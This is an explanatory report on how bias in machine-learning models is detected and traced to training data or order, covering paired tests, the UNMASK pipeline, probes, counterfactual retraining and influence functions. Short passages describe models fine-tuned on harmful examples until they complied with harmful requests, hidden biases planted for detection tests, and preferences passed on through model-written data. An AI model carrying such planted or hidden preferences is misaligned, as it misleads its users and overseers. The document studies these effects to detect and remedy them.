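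The form of the question can hide a bias even when the edit is clean. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) asked models about two groups in separate yes-or-no questions, then made them choose between the groups. In one set of scenarios, where the chosen person gains an advantage, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model favoured neither women nor men in the separate questions, but picked the woman nearly nine times in ten when it had to choose. This is likely because yes-or-no answers can't show which of two people the model prefers if it would accept both.

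In one study, most tests of gender bias showed a larger gap when the model compared two cases directly than when it judged each separately, though one test of racial bias showed the opposite. The difference between the two formats disappeared when the question contained enough information to determine the answer. A hiring program may therefore pass a paired test when it scores one CV at a time, but still show a strong bias when a manager asks it to choose between two similar candidates.

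The wording of a test also affects how strong a bias appears. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked models to make arbitrary choices, 30 times in the same wording and 30 times in different everyday scenarios. When asked for a random popular butterfly, a fine-tuned Olmo 3 model gave "monarch" every time in the repeated wording and in 93% of the scenarios. When asked for a random number, it gave 42 in 73% of its answers to the repeated wording, but in only 13% of the scenarios.

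Across four models and 4,442 questions, one answer dominated in 53% of cases on average. Only a quarter of these preferences persisted when the scenario changed. A test with one fixed wording can therefore find a strong bias that hardly appears in ordinary use, and it can presumably miss a bias that another wording would reveal.

### Searching for biases nobody has named

In the tests described so far, a person chooses which features to vary. Nobody would think of every feature that might matter, so researchers have begun to use language models to generate candidates. Arcuschin and colleagues grouped the applications by similarity and gave a language model only 30 of them. The model's output listed features that could plausibly sway a decision, with instructions for adding or removing each one. The researchers then ran the paired tests, using a stricter significance level because they were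 testing many features.

This search found known gender and race biases without anyone specifying them. It also found that one model favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages, and that two models favoured loan applications written in formal English.

To test the search, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise certain features. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases. That is a good result for biases on the list of candidates, but the search can't test features that the suggesting model never suggests. It also deliberately leaves out any bias towards or against a feature that the tested model often gives as a reason.

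Yang and colleagues searched for misleading features in pictures by starting from a model's mistakes instead of its inputs. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of its 11,225 errors to such a feature, and human annotators agreed in only 194 of those cases. The annotators caught most of GPT-4o's bad suggestions, but they never reviewed the other 9,508 errors, where GPT-4o may have missed real misleading features. Starting from mistakes also requires known correct answers, so it wouldn't work for the hiring decisions, where nobody had established whom the company should interview.

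### UNMASK, step by step

Ravuru and Srivastava's system, UNMASK, combines a search of the training data with edited inputs. Their main test used the sentence-pair task, in which a model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a short computer rule, for example "the second sentence contains *no*, *not* or *never*". This produced 625 candidates.
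2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each rule does what its description claims, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty ones. After the removal of duplicates, 172 rules remained.
3. A program applies every rule to the labelled examples and tests whether the pattern goes with a particular label. It looks for the association in 70% of the data, checks it again in the other 30%, and keeps the ten best rules.
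4. The trained model then classifies examples in which the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. A rule passes if the model still predicts that label more often than it does when the pattern is absent. All ten passed.
5. GPT-4o edits sentence pairs to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The program confirms that the rule no longer applies, and Qwen3-32B judges the new pair without seeing the original label.
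6. The system compares the model's probability for the associated label before and after the edit. If it falls by more than 3 points on average, and the fall is significant at the 1% level, the system concludes that the model uses the pattern.

The third step measures association with an odds ratio. In the sample, 53% of the pairs with a negation in the second sentence were contradictions, compared with about 28% of the other pairs. The odds are 53:47 and 28:72, and their ratio is 2.9. A ratio of 1 would mean no association.

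The sixth step confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar model with more thorough pretraining. The table lists five of the ten patterns, with the average drop in BERT's probability for each.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Fall for BERT | Pairs tested | Confirmed for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than two shared words | implies | 3.5 | 15.0 points | 106 | both |
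| Second sentence much longer | neither | 3.3 | 11.1 points | 93 | both |
| Negation in second sentence | contradicts | 2.9 | 7.9 points | 421 | both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | contradicts | 8.1 | 10.1 points | 47 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" first, "never" or "no" second | contradicts | 10.0 | 7.4 points | 27 | neither |

The last row shows that a strong association in the data doesn't prove that a model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava overstate the result when they take it as a sign that neither model does. The fall of 7.4 points is nearly the same as for negation, which passed easily, but GPT-4o produced only 27 usable pairs. By their calculation, the test had 34% power even at the looser 5% level. If the effect is as large as it looks, detecting it with 80% power at the 1% level would take about 120 pairs.

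As a control, they applied the system to film reviews, where words like "excellent" and "terrible" correlate with the label because they express the opinion the model must recognise. The system confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test. This is the correct result, because an edit that removes "terrible" but keeps the review negative must express the same opinion in other words. The control used only one training run of one model.

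For the abusive comments, the system confirmed all ten patterns in both models. Removing words for racial or religious groups lowered the probability of the label "abusive" by more than 40 percentage points. But when a comment contained several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so these figures are upper limits on each pattern's individual effect. A person who checked 100 edits from the two tasks found that 94 left the correct answer unchanged.

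UNMASK can't find a pattern that the proposing model doesn't suggest. For the abusive comments, GPT-4o's patterns covered six of the eight identities in the dataset's labels but missed "male" and "female". A simple count of the words most associated with abuse returned only insults and none of the identities. The smaller GPT-4o-mini tended to write vague descriptions and faulty rules.

Ravuru and Srivastava also repeated the first three steps on the sentence pairs with another model, gpt-oss-120b. Eight of its ten best patterns matched GPT-4o's, but it missed two that combined features of both sentences. They didn't repeat the editing steps, so it is unknown whether the choice of model affects which patterns the system confirms.

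The system's rules can count words or compare lengths, but no short rule can capture a sarcastic tone or an unusual topic. The system also currently needs a model that gives a probability for each label, and the two models tested are small classifiers by current standards.

### Why a clean data audit does not clear a model

A developer can also inspect the training data by counting groups, labels and words and looking for associations between them. This can reveal a missing group or slanted labels before training, but it can't establish what the model will learn. BERT and RoBERTa trained on the same sentence pairs, so an audit would have given the same results for both, yet the editing step confirmed three patterns for BERT but not for RoBERTa.

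An audit may also flag associations that aren't biases. Ravuru and Srivastava ran their first three steps on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. In its safety section, answers that refused a request for personal information were always preferred, with an odds ratio of 161. Refusing is probably right in such cases, but the statistics alone can't distinguish a correct rule from a shortcut.

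The more serious problem is that a model can be biased even when an inspection of its training data finds nothing wrong. Bias can come from training order, which doesn't change the contents of the dataset. Ganesh and colleagues shifted accuracy between groups by reordering the data in a single epoch. Data written by a model can also carry a preference that no reader would notice, as in subliminal learning.

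Combinations of features can hide a bias in plain sight. Take 400 past loan decisions, divided equally by gender and by length of credit history:

| | Short history | Long history | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 30 of 100 approved | 70 of 100 approved | 50% |
| Men | 70 of 100 approved | 30 of 100 approved | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Auditing one feature at a time can miss a bias that depends on a combination of features. For example, a network can learn that women with a short credit history are usually rejected, even if separate audits of gender and credit history find nothing. Checking all pairs of features would reveal this bias, but 20 yes-or-no features have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and the number of examples in each combination shrinks quickly as more features are combined.

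Even when a bias is known, its source can be hard to find by reading the training data. Vo and colleagues tried to trace 1,590 of Olmo 3's strong preferences to the 2.15 million examples used for its supervised fine-tuning. They searched for short answers on the same topic that contained the preferred choice, but could trace only a small fraction of the preferences this way. This is partly because many of the preferences already existed after pretraining, and the search didn't cover the pretraining text.

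### Looking inside the model

A tester with access to the parameters can also examine activations, usually with a probe, the kind of simple classifier that detected the order in which a model had learned made-up names. To look for gender bias in a hiring model, the tester records the model's activations for many CVs and trains a probe to predict each applicant's gender from them. If the probe succeeds on CVs it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about gender, even if no CV states it.

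Finding information in a model with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it to make decisions. If a CV mentions a women's football club, a model that processes the text will represent this somehow, whether or not it affects the outcome. A probe also needs examples labelled for the property in question, so it can't find a bias that nobody has thought of.

One way to test whether a network uses a piece of information is to erase it and see whether the network's decisions change. Ravuru and Srivastava tried this with LEACE, a method that removes chosen directions from the activations. On film reviews, where the editing step had found no shortcuts, erasing the directions for the suspected patterns lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%. The directions evidently also carried information the model needed for the task. A change in behaviour after erasure therefore does not show by itself that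 the model relied on the property being tested.

Another approach compares activations before and after fine-tuning. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) measures how far fine-tuning shifts a model's internal representation of different social groups. Three fine-tuning runs of a Llama model with different seeds gave almost the same shifts, with a standard deviation of 0.003 on each of two datasets. This repeatability is useful for monitoring, but a tester can't infer from it how much the model's answers will change. Scores based on the answers can still differ between seeds, as they did in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*.

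### Testing the next checkpoint

Each of these tests describes only the checkpoint tested. Further training changes the parameters, so a bias can grow, shrink or be replaced by another. Vo and colleagues asked their 4,442 questions at four stages of Olmo 3's training. One answer dominated in 17.8% of the questions after pretraining, 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2% after preference tuning and 51.5% after reinforcement learning. The first figure isn't strictly comparable, because the pretrained model received the questions in a different format. Most of the added preferences depended on the wording. The share that survived a change of scenario rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%.

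Two models can also have a similar number of biases but differ in which ones they have. On the loan applications, Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model without that reasoning training. They found the same number of unmentioned biases in both, but suggest that the reasoning training changed which ones appeared.

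In Ganesh and colleagues' small networks, the gap between women and men changed from epoch to epoch. It also varied widely between runs that used established methods for reducing bias. If a developer tests many checkpoints and releases the one with the smallest measured gap, the choice may therefore depend partly on luck. Suppose 50 checkpoints all have a real gap of 6 points, and each is tested on a separate sample with a standard error of 2 points. The smallest measured gap will be about 1.5 points, but testing that checkpoint again on new cases will probably show a gap close to 6 points.

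## How a bias is traced to data or to order

Subgroup tests and paired inputs can show that a model has a bias, but not which part of its training caused it. The most direct way to find the cause is counterfactual retraining, which means training the model again with one thing changed and checking whether the bias comes back.

### Changing the data and the order separately

In the earlier example, the bank's loan model has a wrongful rejection rate 8 percentage points higher for women than for men. The developer suspects that a few thousand old decisions from one branch caused the gap, but it could also have arisen by chance from the order in which the model saw its data. A two-by-two experiment can separate these explanations. The developer trains models with and without the suspect decisions, each in the original order and in several new random orders, always from the same starting parameters.

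The released model already supplies one of the four results. Two of the others say most about the cause.

| Average gap with all data, new orders | Gap without the suspect decisions, original order | Most likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 points | 1 point | The suspect decisions, in almost any order |
| 1 point | 8 points | The original order of the other data |
| 1 point | 1 point | The suspect decisions in that particular order |
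| 8 points | 8 points | Something else, such as the rest of the data or the training method |

Real results will usually fall between these patterns. The remaining runs leave out the suspect decisions and use new orders. They show whether removing those decisions would also help the next version of the model, which will be trained in a new order anyway.

To keep the order matched, the developer has to delete the suspect decisions and leave their places empty. If the next examples move up to fill the gaps, every later batch changes, so the order changes along with the data. Even with the order matched, one pair of runs proves little, because a small early difference can send a network towards a different low point of the loss. The developer needs to repeat the comparison in several orders.

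Matching reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose the gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, and removing the suspect decisions narrows it by 2 points on average. If every run has its own order, a test at the 5% level with 80% power needs about 70 runs. If the gaps of matched runs have a correlation of 0.9, six pairs (12 runs) are enough.

Training a small loan model twelve times costs little. One run of the larger Olmo 3 model takes about 47 days before post-training, so twelve runs on the same hardware would take a year and a half to test one suspicion about one bias. The largest models cost far more to train even once, which rules out the experiment for them.

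Tracing a bias takes even more computation when no particular training data is suspected. *LoRIF* (2026) describes an experiment that measured the effects of 50 training examples on GPT2-small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. For each of 50 random seeds, the experimenters trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example, for a total of 2,550 runs. Models with the same seed had the same starting parameters, order and batches. The Pythia models trained on about 146 million sequences of text, so leaving out each sequence just once would take 146 million runs.

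Published experiments tend to cover only part of this design, but some allow a rough comparison of the effects of data and chance. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) retrained three small models on many random subsets of their data, with several seeds for each subset. They divided the variance between seeds by the variance between subsets. For the median test input, the ratio was 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and 0.19 for BERT on pairs of questions and sentences.

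Chance in training accounted for about 77% of the variation in the image classifier's outputs, but only 28% and 16% in the two language models. The seed can affect both the starting parameters and the order of the training data, so these figures don't measure the effect of order alone. They also depend on how much the subsets differ from each other.

### Estimating the effect of one example

Training-data attribution tries to estimate what an example contributed without retraining the model. It usually aims at leave-one-out influence, the change in the loss on some test input when one example $z^*$ is missing from the training set:

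$$\text{LOO}(z^*) = \ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta_{-z^*}) - \ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameters after training on all the data, and $\theta_{-z^*}$ is the parameters after training without the example $z^*$. A positive value means the example helped. To study a bias, an investigator can replace the test loss with a measure of the bias, such as the difference between the loan model's average scores for women and for men.

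The best-known estimate is the influence function, which comes from statistics and is much older than today's neural networks:

$$F(z^*) = \nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla\ell(z^*;\theta)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last gradient measures how strongly the example's loss responds to small changes in the finished model's parameters. Multiplying it by the inverse of $H$, the Hessian of the total training loss, converts it into a change in the parameters, which is large in directions where the curvature is low and small where it is high. The first gradient converts this parameter change into a change in the test loss.

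Suppose the single-dose model is trained on 20 patients, of whom 19 need 10 mg and one needs 20 mg. With half the squared error as its loss, it again predicts 10.5 mg. The exceptional patient's gradient is 10.5 − 20 = −9.5 and the total curvature is 20, so the change estimated by this method for leaving that patient out is −9.5/20 = −0.475 mg. Retraining without the patient gives 10 mg, a change of −0.5 mg.

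The estimate is good here because the loss is shaped like a single bowl and the model has reached the bottom. A language model meets neither condition, since its loss has many low points and developers normally stop training while the loss is still falling.

The influence function also doesn't account for when the model saw an example, because the Hessian and both gradients come from the finished model. Two copies of the same text therefore get the same score, even if the model saw one in its first batch and the other in its last. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) derives that the score would equal the example's average effect over all the positions it could have had if the parameters, the curvature and the learning rate stayed constant throughout a long training run.

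### Following an update to the end of the run

To capture the effect of position, Wang and colleagues use trajectory-specific influence, an idea that Hara and colleagues introduced in 2019. This is the change in the test loss when an example is missing from one step $s$ of one particular run, while all the other batches stay as they were. To a first approximation, it equals

$$\frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\,\nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta_T)^\top \left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_k H_k)\right] \nabla\ell(z^*;\theta_s)$$

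The gradient on the right is now computed with the parameters at step $s$, when the model was trained on the example. The product has one factor for each later step, which describes how that step alters what remains of the earlier update. In each factor, $H_k$ is the Hessian for the batch at step $k$ and $I$ is the identity matrix.

With one parameter, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 0.5, each later step multiplies an update's effect by 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. About 60% of the effect remains after 10 steps and about 8% after 50. Moving an example from 50 steps before the end of training to 10 steps before it would make its remaining effect more than seven times as large. An investigator could use this calculation to estimate how order changes a single example's effect.

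A real network has a different curvature in each direction. At a curvature of 0.01, the update keeps 95% of its effect after 50 steps. If the curvature is negative, as on a ridge between two low points, each step multiplies the effect by more than 1. At −0.5, the effect grows more than 11-fold in 50 steps, so a single early example could in principle determine which side of the ridge a network ends up on.

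An example's influence shrinks most when later examples resemble it. Wang and colleagues approximate each batch's Hessian from the gradients of its examples, so an update fades fastest in directions where later examples also have large gradients. In their example, an early text about quantum computing loses its influence if many similar texts follow, because the model could have learned the same things from those. The text keeps more of its influence if it remains one of the few on the subject.

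A training example can have low influence even if the model has not forgotten it. If a thousand texts make the same false claim, leaving out any one of them changes almost nothing, although together they may be the entire cause of a bias. An investigator who looks only for individual examples with high influence scores could miss them.

Calculating the product exactly is impossible for a large model, so Wang and colleagues approximate it by storing a compressed gradient for every example during training, then working backwards from the last step. For a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of its usual text collection, their method used about 170 gigabytes of storage and was about 16 times as fast as an efficient version of the influence function.

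### High influence at the start and at the end

Wang and colleagues found that average influence in the Pythia model was very high for about the first 2,000 steps, less than 4% of the run. It then fell to a low level for a long stretch before gradually rising again. If every update shrank by the same percentage at each later step, influence would instead rise throughout training.

The early peak arises because gradients are large at first and then shrink quickly. Under the approximation above, curvature is proportional to the square of the gradient, so later steps erase much less of the preceding updates than early steps would. A one-parameter calculation reproduces the pattern. Suppose the gradient is 10 for the first 20 steps and 1 for the next 2,000, and each of the first 20 steps shrinks earlier updates by 5%. Curvature is a hundred times lower in the later steps, so each of them shrinks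 earlier updates by only 0.05%.

| When the update happens | Initial size | Share that survives | Remaining effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the very start | 10 | 13% | 1.3 |
| Just after the first 20 steps | 1 | 37% | 0.37 |
| At the last step | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The first update loses the largest share of its effect but still has the largest effect at the end, because it started out ten times as large. This could explain both the primacy and recency effects.

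Wang and colleagues divided each score by the learning rate at that step, so their curve shows the influence of an update at a standard learning rate. In actual training, the learning rate rises from zero during those first 2,000 steps and falls again towards the end, which lowers the influence of both the earliest and the latest batches. The curve's rise at the end is therefore compatible with Bergsma and colleagues' finding that valuable data is often best placed before the last steps.

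An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the importance of the two phases. They trained models on batches of examples selected for having gradients that pointed in a similar direction to those of a validation set. Selecting examples this way only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement from selecting them throughout training.

However, influence didn't rise at the end of training when an already pretrained GPT-2 continued training on the same kind of text. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, but the language models were trained with AdamW.

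### Literature early, science later

The average curve doesn't show which kinds of text matter at each stage. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, investigated this in 18 configurations of the Pythia and PolyPythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured how far an example's update moved the model towards its own final parameters $\theta_T$. For a whole batch whose update is $\Delta$, this contribution is

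$$\lVert\theta_T-\theta_t\rVert^2-\lVert\theta_T-\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2 = 2\Delta^\top(\theta_T-\theta_t)-\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

If a model's only parameter ends training at 10, an update that moves it from 4 to 5 reduces its squared distance from that final value from 36 to 25, so the update's contribution is 11. Nishida and colleagues split each batch's contribution among its examples. They then looked at the examples with the highest and lowest 5% of contributions, after drawing equal numbers from each subject area.

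In the first half of training, many of the texts with the lowest contributions were about science and computing. Later, fewer of them were and more were literature, while scientific and technical texts became more common among those with the highest contributions. This shift appeared at all the model sizes and in nearly all the repeated runs. In the models where Nishida and colleagues could vary training order and starting parameters separately, changing the order affected the pattern somewhat more than changing the starting parameters did.

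Nishida and colleagues didn't retrain any model with a different mixture, so their results don't show that literature early in training causes a model's literary habits, or that moving science texts to the end would make it better at science. Distance between parameters is also a poor guide to behaviour, since a small change to some parameters can affect answers more than a large change to others. When the researchers scored the examples by their effect on the loss for texts in particular subjects, the shift from literature to science did not consistently appear.

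### Tests against actual retraining

Attribution scores are estimates, so researchers check them by retraining small models. The standard check is the linear datamodeling score. They draw random subsets of the training data, retrain the model on each, and record its output on a test input. They also predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, which is 1 if both put the subsets in the same order and around 0 if they are unrelated. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) reports that such checks take hundreds or even thousands of retrainings.

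Chance in training lowers the score even when the attribution is right. Vary and colleagues show that if $\rho$ is the true correlation, $\lambda$ the ratio of seed variance to subset variance and $R$ the number of runs averaged for each subset, the measured correlation is about

$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

The image classifier has a ratio of 3.43, so even a perfect method would score only 0.48 with one training run per subset and 0.77 with five. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. The randomness of training also adds noise to leave-one-out tests, so *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) recommends averaging those over several runs too.

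In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) eliminated the noise by fixing the starting parameters, the order of the training examples and every other random choice. They worked back through the whole run to calculate exactly how the finished model's loss would respond to a tiny change in the weight of each training example. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results when they retrained an image classifier without a random 1% of its data, and 0.97 for the fine-tuning of Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. Older methods reached 0.25 on the image classifier and did no better than guessing on the language model.

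Part of this difference may arise because the older methods estimate the average result of many runs, not the result of a single run. MAGIC also requires a training procedure in which the effects of small changes to the data vary smoothly. Many standard procedures must be modified to meet this requirement.

Estimates that need less computation vary much more in accuracy. Deng, Hu and colleagues (*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, 2026) removed single examples from single training steps, retrained with everything else unchanged, and compared the results with estimates from two versions of trajectory-specific influence. One version assumes plain gradient descent, as Wang and colleagues did, and the other follows AdamW, the optimizer used to train the models.

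| Model | Learning rate | Correlation, formula for plain gradient descent | Correlation, formula for AdamW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image classifier for digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Image classifier for digits | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, continued pretraining | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, continued pretraining | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
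| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the right optimizer improved the estimate every time, but a high learning rate could still make it nearly worthless. The formula assumes that each step responds linearly to a change. This assumption becomes less accurate as steps get larger, and the errors add up over later steps. Estimates are therefore least reliable for early examples, which are the ones needed to test for a primacy effect. This is a reason to treat the measured early peak with some caution.

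A high correlation over random subsets doesn't guarantee that a method can find the cause of a bias. Removing a random 1% of the data takes out a little of everything, whereas removing a slanted source takes out a group of similar texts. Suppose either of two articles is enough to teach a model a false claim. Leaving out either one alone has no effect, so their individual effects add up to zero, but leaving out both keeps the model from learning the claim. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes more generally that sums of individual scores can lose information about joint effects. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that attribution gets worse when the training text contains redundant or distracting documents, as large web collections do.

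A brittleness test is closer to what someone investigating a bias needs. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes it as counting how many of the most influential training examples testers must remove before the model's prediction changes. If removing the 50 top-ranked loan decisions from the training data reverses a rejection, and removing 50 random ones never does, the top-ranked decisions include at least part of the cause.

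### Critics of influence functions, and the replies

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) make the sharpest criticism. They fine-tuned two chat models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples until the models answered harmful requests. They then tested whether they could use attribution to find the harmful examples that led to those answers.

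When half of the examples were harmful, three influence-based methods picked a harmful one 82.5% to 95% of the time. When only 8% were harmful, the rate fell to between 0.1% and 7.3% for Llama 2 and between 10% and 21.2% for Mistral. Picking at random would succeed about 8% of the time. A simpler method, which finds training examples that produce similar activations, was right at least 96% of the time.

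Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failures. Nobody can calculate the inverse Hessian of such a large model accurately. Fine-tuning often stops before the parameters have settled, although the theory assumes they have. A change in parameters also doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in what the model does.

The test assumes that the harmful examples are the influential ones. They clearly were influential as a group, since models fine-tuned on harmless examples alone almost never complied with harmful requests, while models fine-tuned on the mixture complied about 90% of the time. But 20 examples that all teach the same thing may each have little leave-one-out influence, because the other 19 remain. A perfectly accurate method could therefore rank each of them low. Searching for similar texts isn't a safe substitute either. In subliminal learning, such a search would probably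 miss the numbers that make a student model prefer owls, because those numbers have no visible connection to owls.

Defenders of influence functions reply that critics compare them with the wrong thing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) points out that influence functions in neural networks approximate the proximal Bregman response function. This is roughly how the finished model would change if training continued with more or less weight on one example, while a penalty kept its parameters and other outputs close to what they were. That may be useful, but it doesn't tell an investigator what would have happened if the example had been missing from the start.

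Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that attribution should predict how the whole range of results depends on the data, because training on one dataset can produce many different models. This gives a different defence of influence functions, which then follow as a limiting case of tracing updates through training, even if the loss isn't bowl-shaped. The approach can also identify examples that change how much runs vary without changing the average, which single-run methods would miss.

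MAGIC's accuracy suggests that the effect of removing random training data can be predicted very well from the effect of slightly changing the weight given to that data. Much of the trouble with such predictions apparently comes from shortcuts taken to reduce computation. The distributional approach averages attribution over many runs, so it concerns $b(K)$, the bias that a dataset and method usually produce. Only attribution for the released model's own run, the kind MAGIC computes, can also explain $d_r(K)$, the part that came from chance in that run.

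### From a traced cause to a remedy

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that a text's past influence on a model is different from its value for future training. Texts that helped form an ability may be redundant once the model has it, and other texts may become useful only after the model has learned the basics. Matlin and colleagues recommend using attribution to discover properties of useful or harmful data, then testing whether choosing data by those properties helps in new training runs.

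They distinguish five claims that developers might make, each of which needs its own evidence. Applied to a bias, the claims and their limits look like this:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| These texts contributed to the bias | Attribution scores for a stated change to the data | Whether changing such texts will help in future |
| A certain property explains their effect | Reading them and comparing rival explanations | Whether the model really depends on that property |
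| The property predicts new cases | Predictions on cases not used to find it | Whether changing the data will have the predicted effect |
| Changing the data reduces the bias | A controlled comparison, including side effects | Whether the explanation was right and whether the remedy works elsewhere |
| The data shaped the model's calculations in a certain way | A tested account of its internal workings | Which data to choose next time |

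Matlin and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment by Coalson and colleagues (2025), who used influence functions to trace toxic language in a small Pythia model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33% but noticeably weakened the model's general language ability.

Scores for whole documents had not separated toxic passages from common function words and odd words in harmless texts. When the researchers corrected for this and penalised only small clusters of high-scoring words, which made up about 2% of the text, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. Choices made with the small model also worked for models of up to 1 billion parameters on the same text. It isn't known whether they would work on other text, or whether a simple filter for toxic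 words would have done as well.

Matlin and colleagues report no experiments of their own, but they state what would refute their position. If rules derived from attribution don't outperform simpler data-selection methods on new text, with the same total amount of computation, attribution shouldn't guide pretraining. It could still help explain why an existing model is biased, as long as the investigator doesn't assume that a high attribution score identifies a remedy.

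### Who has the training records

The stronger methods all need more than the finished model. An influence function needs the parameters and the training examples. Trajectory-specific influence also needs the order of the batches, the learning rates and, ideally, the gradients from every step. If only checkpoints are available, Wang and colleagues suggest treating the training between two checkpoints as a single update, which makes the estimate cruder.

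The Pythia and PolyPythia models are unusually well documented. Researchers can download 154 checkpoints for each run and reconstruct which texts the model saw between any two of them. For most of training, though, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and the model sees about a million text sequences in that interval.

Nishida and colleagues tested how much this matters by retraining three such intervals in the smallest model and saving every step. Scores calculated from the checkpoints alone were again least accurate for early data, with a rank correlation with the exact scores of 0.59 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late.

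Olmo 3 offers similar access to a much newer and larger model, with 32 billion parameters compared with 12 billion for the largest Pythia. A two-by-two experiment is still too expensive at that size, but full access lets outsiders check a developer's explanation of a bias or look for a better one.

For closed models, whose developers disclose little about training data, outsiders generally have none of these records. A broad description such as "web text, books and code" does not identify which texts the model was trained on, how often or when. Outsiders who can query such a model can still run subgroup tests and test it with paired inputs, but only its developer can trace a bias they find to particular data or to the order of training.

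## Why biased outputs can look correct

Most people who use a model never run subgroup or paired-input tests. They judge it by how reasonable and confident its answers sound, what reasons the answers include, whether the few answers they check are correct, and whether another model gives the same answers. These signals catch many scattered errors, but all of them can miss a systematic bias.

### One decision at a time

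Suppose a hiring model scores applications out of 100, shortlists everyone with 60 or more, and takes one point off each woman's score. Only women who deserved at least 60 but less than 61 lose their place. These are the closest calls, so a careful manager could defend each rejection. If 50 of every 100 women deserved a place and four of those 50 fell in that band, the model shortlists 46 and rejects 54. An unbiased model would still have rejected 50 of those 54. About 7% of the rejected women therefore lost their place because of the bias, but nobody can tell from a woman's own result whether she is one of them.

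A single rejection is also very weak evidence about the model. A biased model is only 1.08 times as likely to produce it as a fair one, so an observer who put the chance of bias at 50% should raise it to 52%. Detecting a gap of this size takes about 2,400 cases in each group, according to the sample-size formula for two groups.

In Arcuschin and colleagues' loan test, a sentence about religion changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's decisions. For one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one answer and found that good creditworthiness outweighed it in the other. A loan officer who read only one of these answers would have had little reason to object. Yet even the small gaps the researchers found in hiring would affect tens of thousands of decisions if companies used such models widely.

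When someone can check a model's answer directly, a single output can reveal an error. A wrong greatest common divisor is one example, although it takes more cases to learn whether the error follows a pattern. Decisions that involve judgement rarely have an answer that can be checked this way, so bias in them appears only in the rates of different outcomes across many cases.

### Spot checks

Checking a random sample of outputs seems like the obvious remedy. Suppose that 5% of cases belong to a kind on which the model errs 20% of the time, and that it makes no other errors. Its overall error rate is then 1%, and the chance that a random check of 100 outputs contains any error is

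$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

A checker needs more than one error to see a pattern, but only 26% of such checks contain two or more, and 8% contain three or more. The sample will typically include about five cases of the affected kind, and the model will usually get four of them right, so even someone who looked at those cases separately might not worry. These figures assume that the checker recognises every error. If half the errors look correct, the chance of finding any falls to 39%.

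Finding no errors in a sample of outputs doesn't rule out a serious bias. If a model had an error rate of 3%, a reviewer who checked 100 random outputs would find no errors about one time in 20. If all the model's errors fell within the same 5% of cases, it would get 60% of those cases wrong.

Everyday use is also a spot check, but not a random one. Someone whose work is all of the affected kind gets a wrong answer one time in five, while a colleague in another department may not see one for years. The two can disagree about whether the model is reliable even if both report their experience honestly.

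Random checks are still a good way to estimate the overall error rate, but choosing cases by kind is a better way to find a bias. A sample of twenty cases of the affected kind has a 99% chance of containing at least one error. However, someone must first suspect the right kind, such as the scans from the portable machine.

### Confidence and repeated answers

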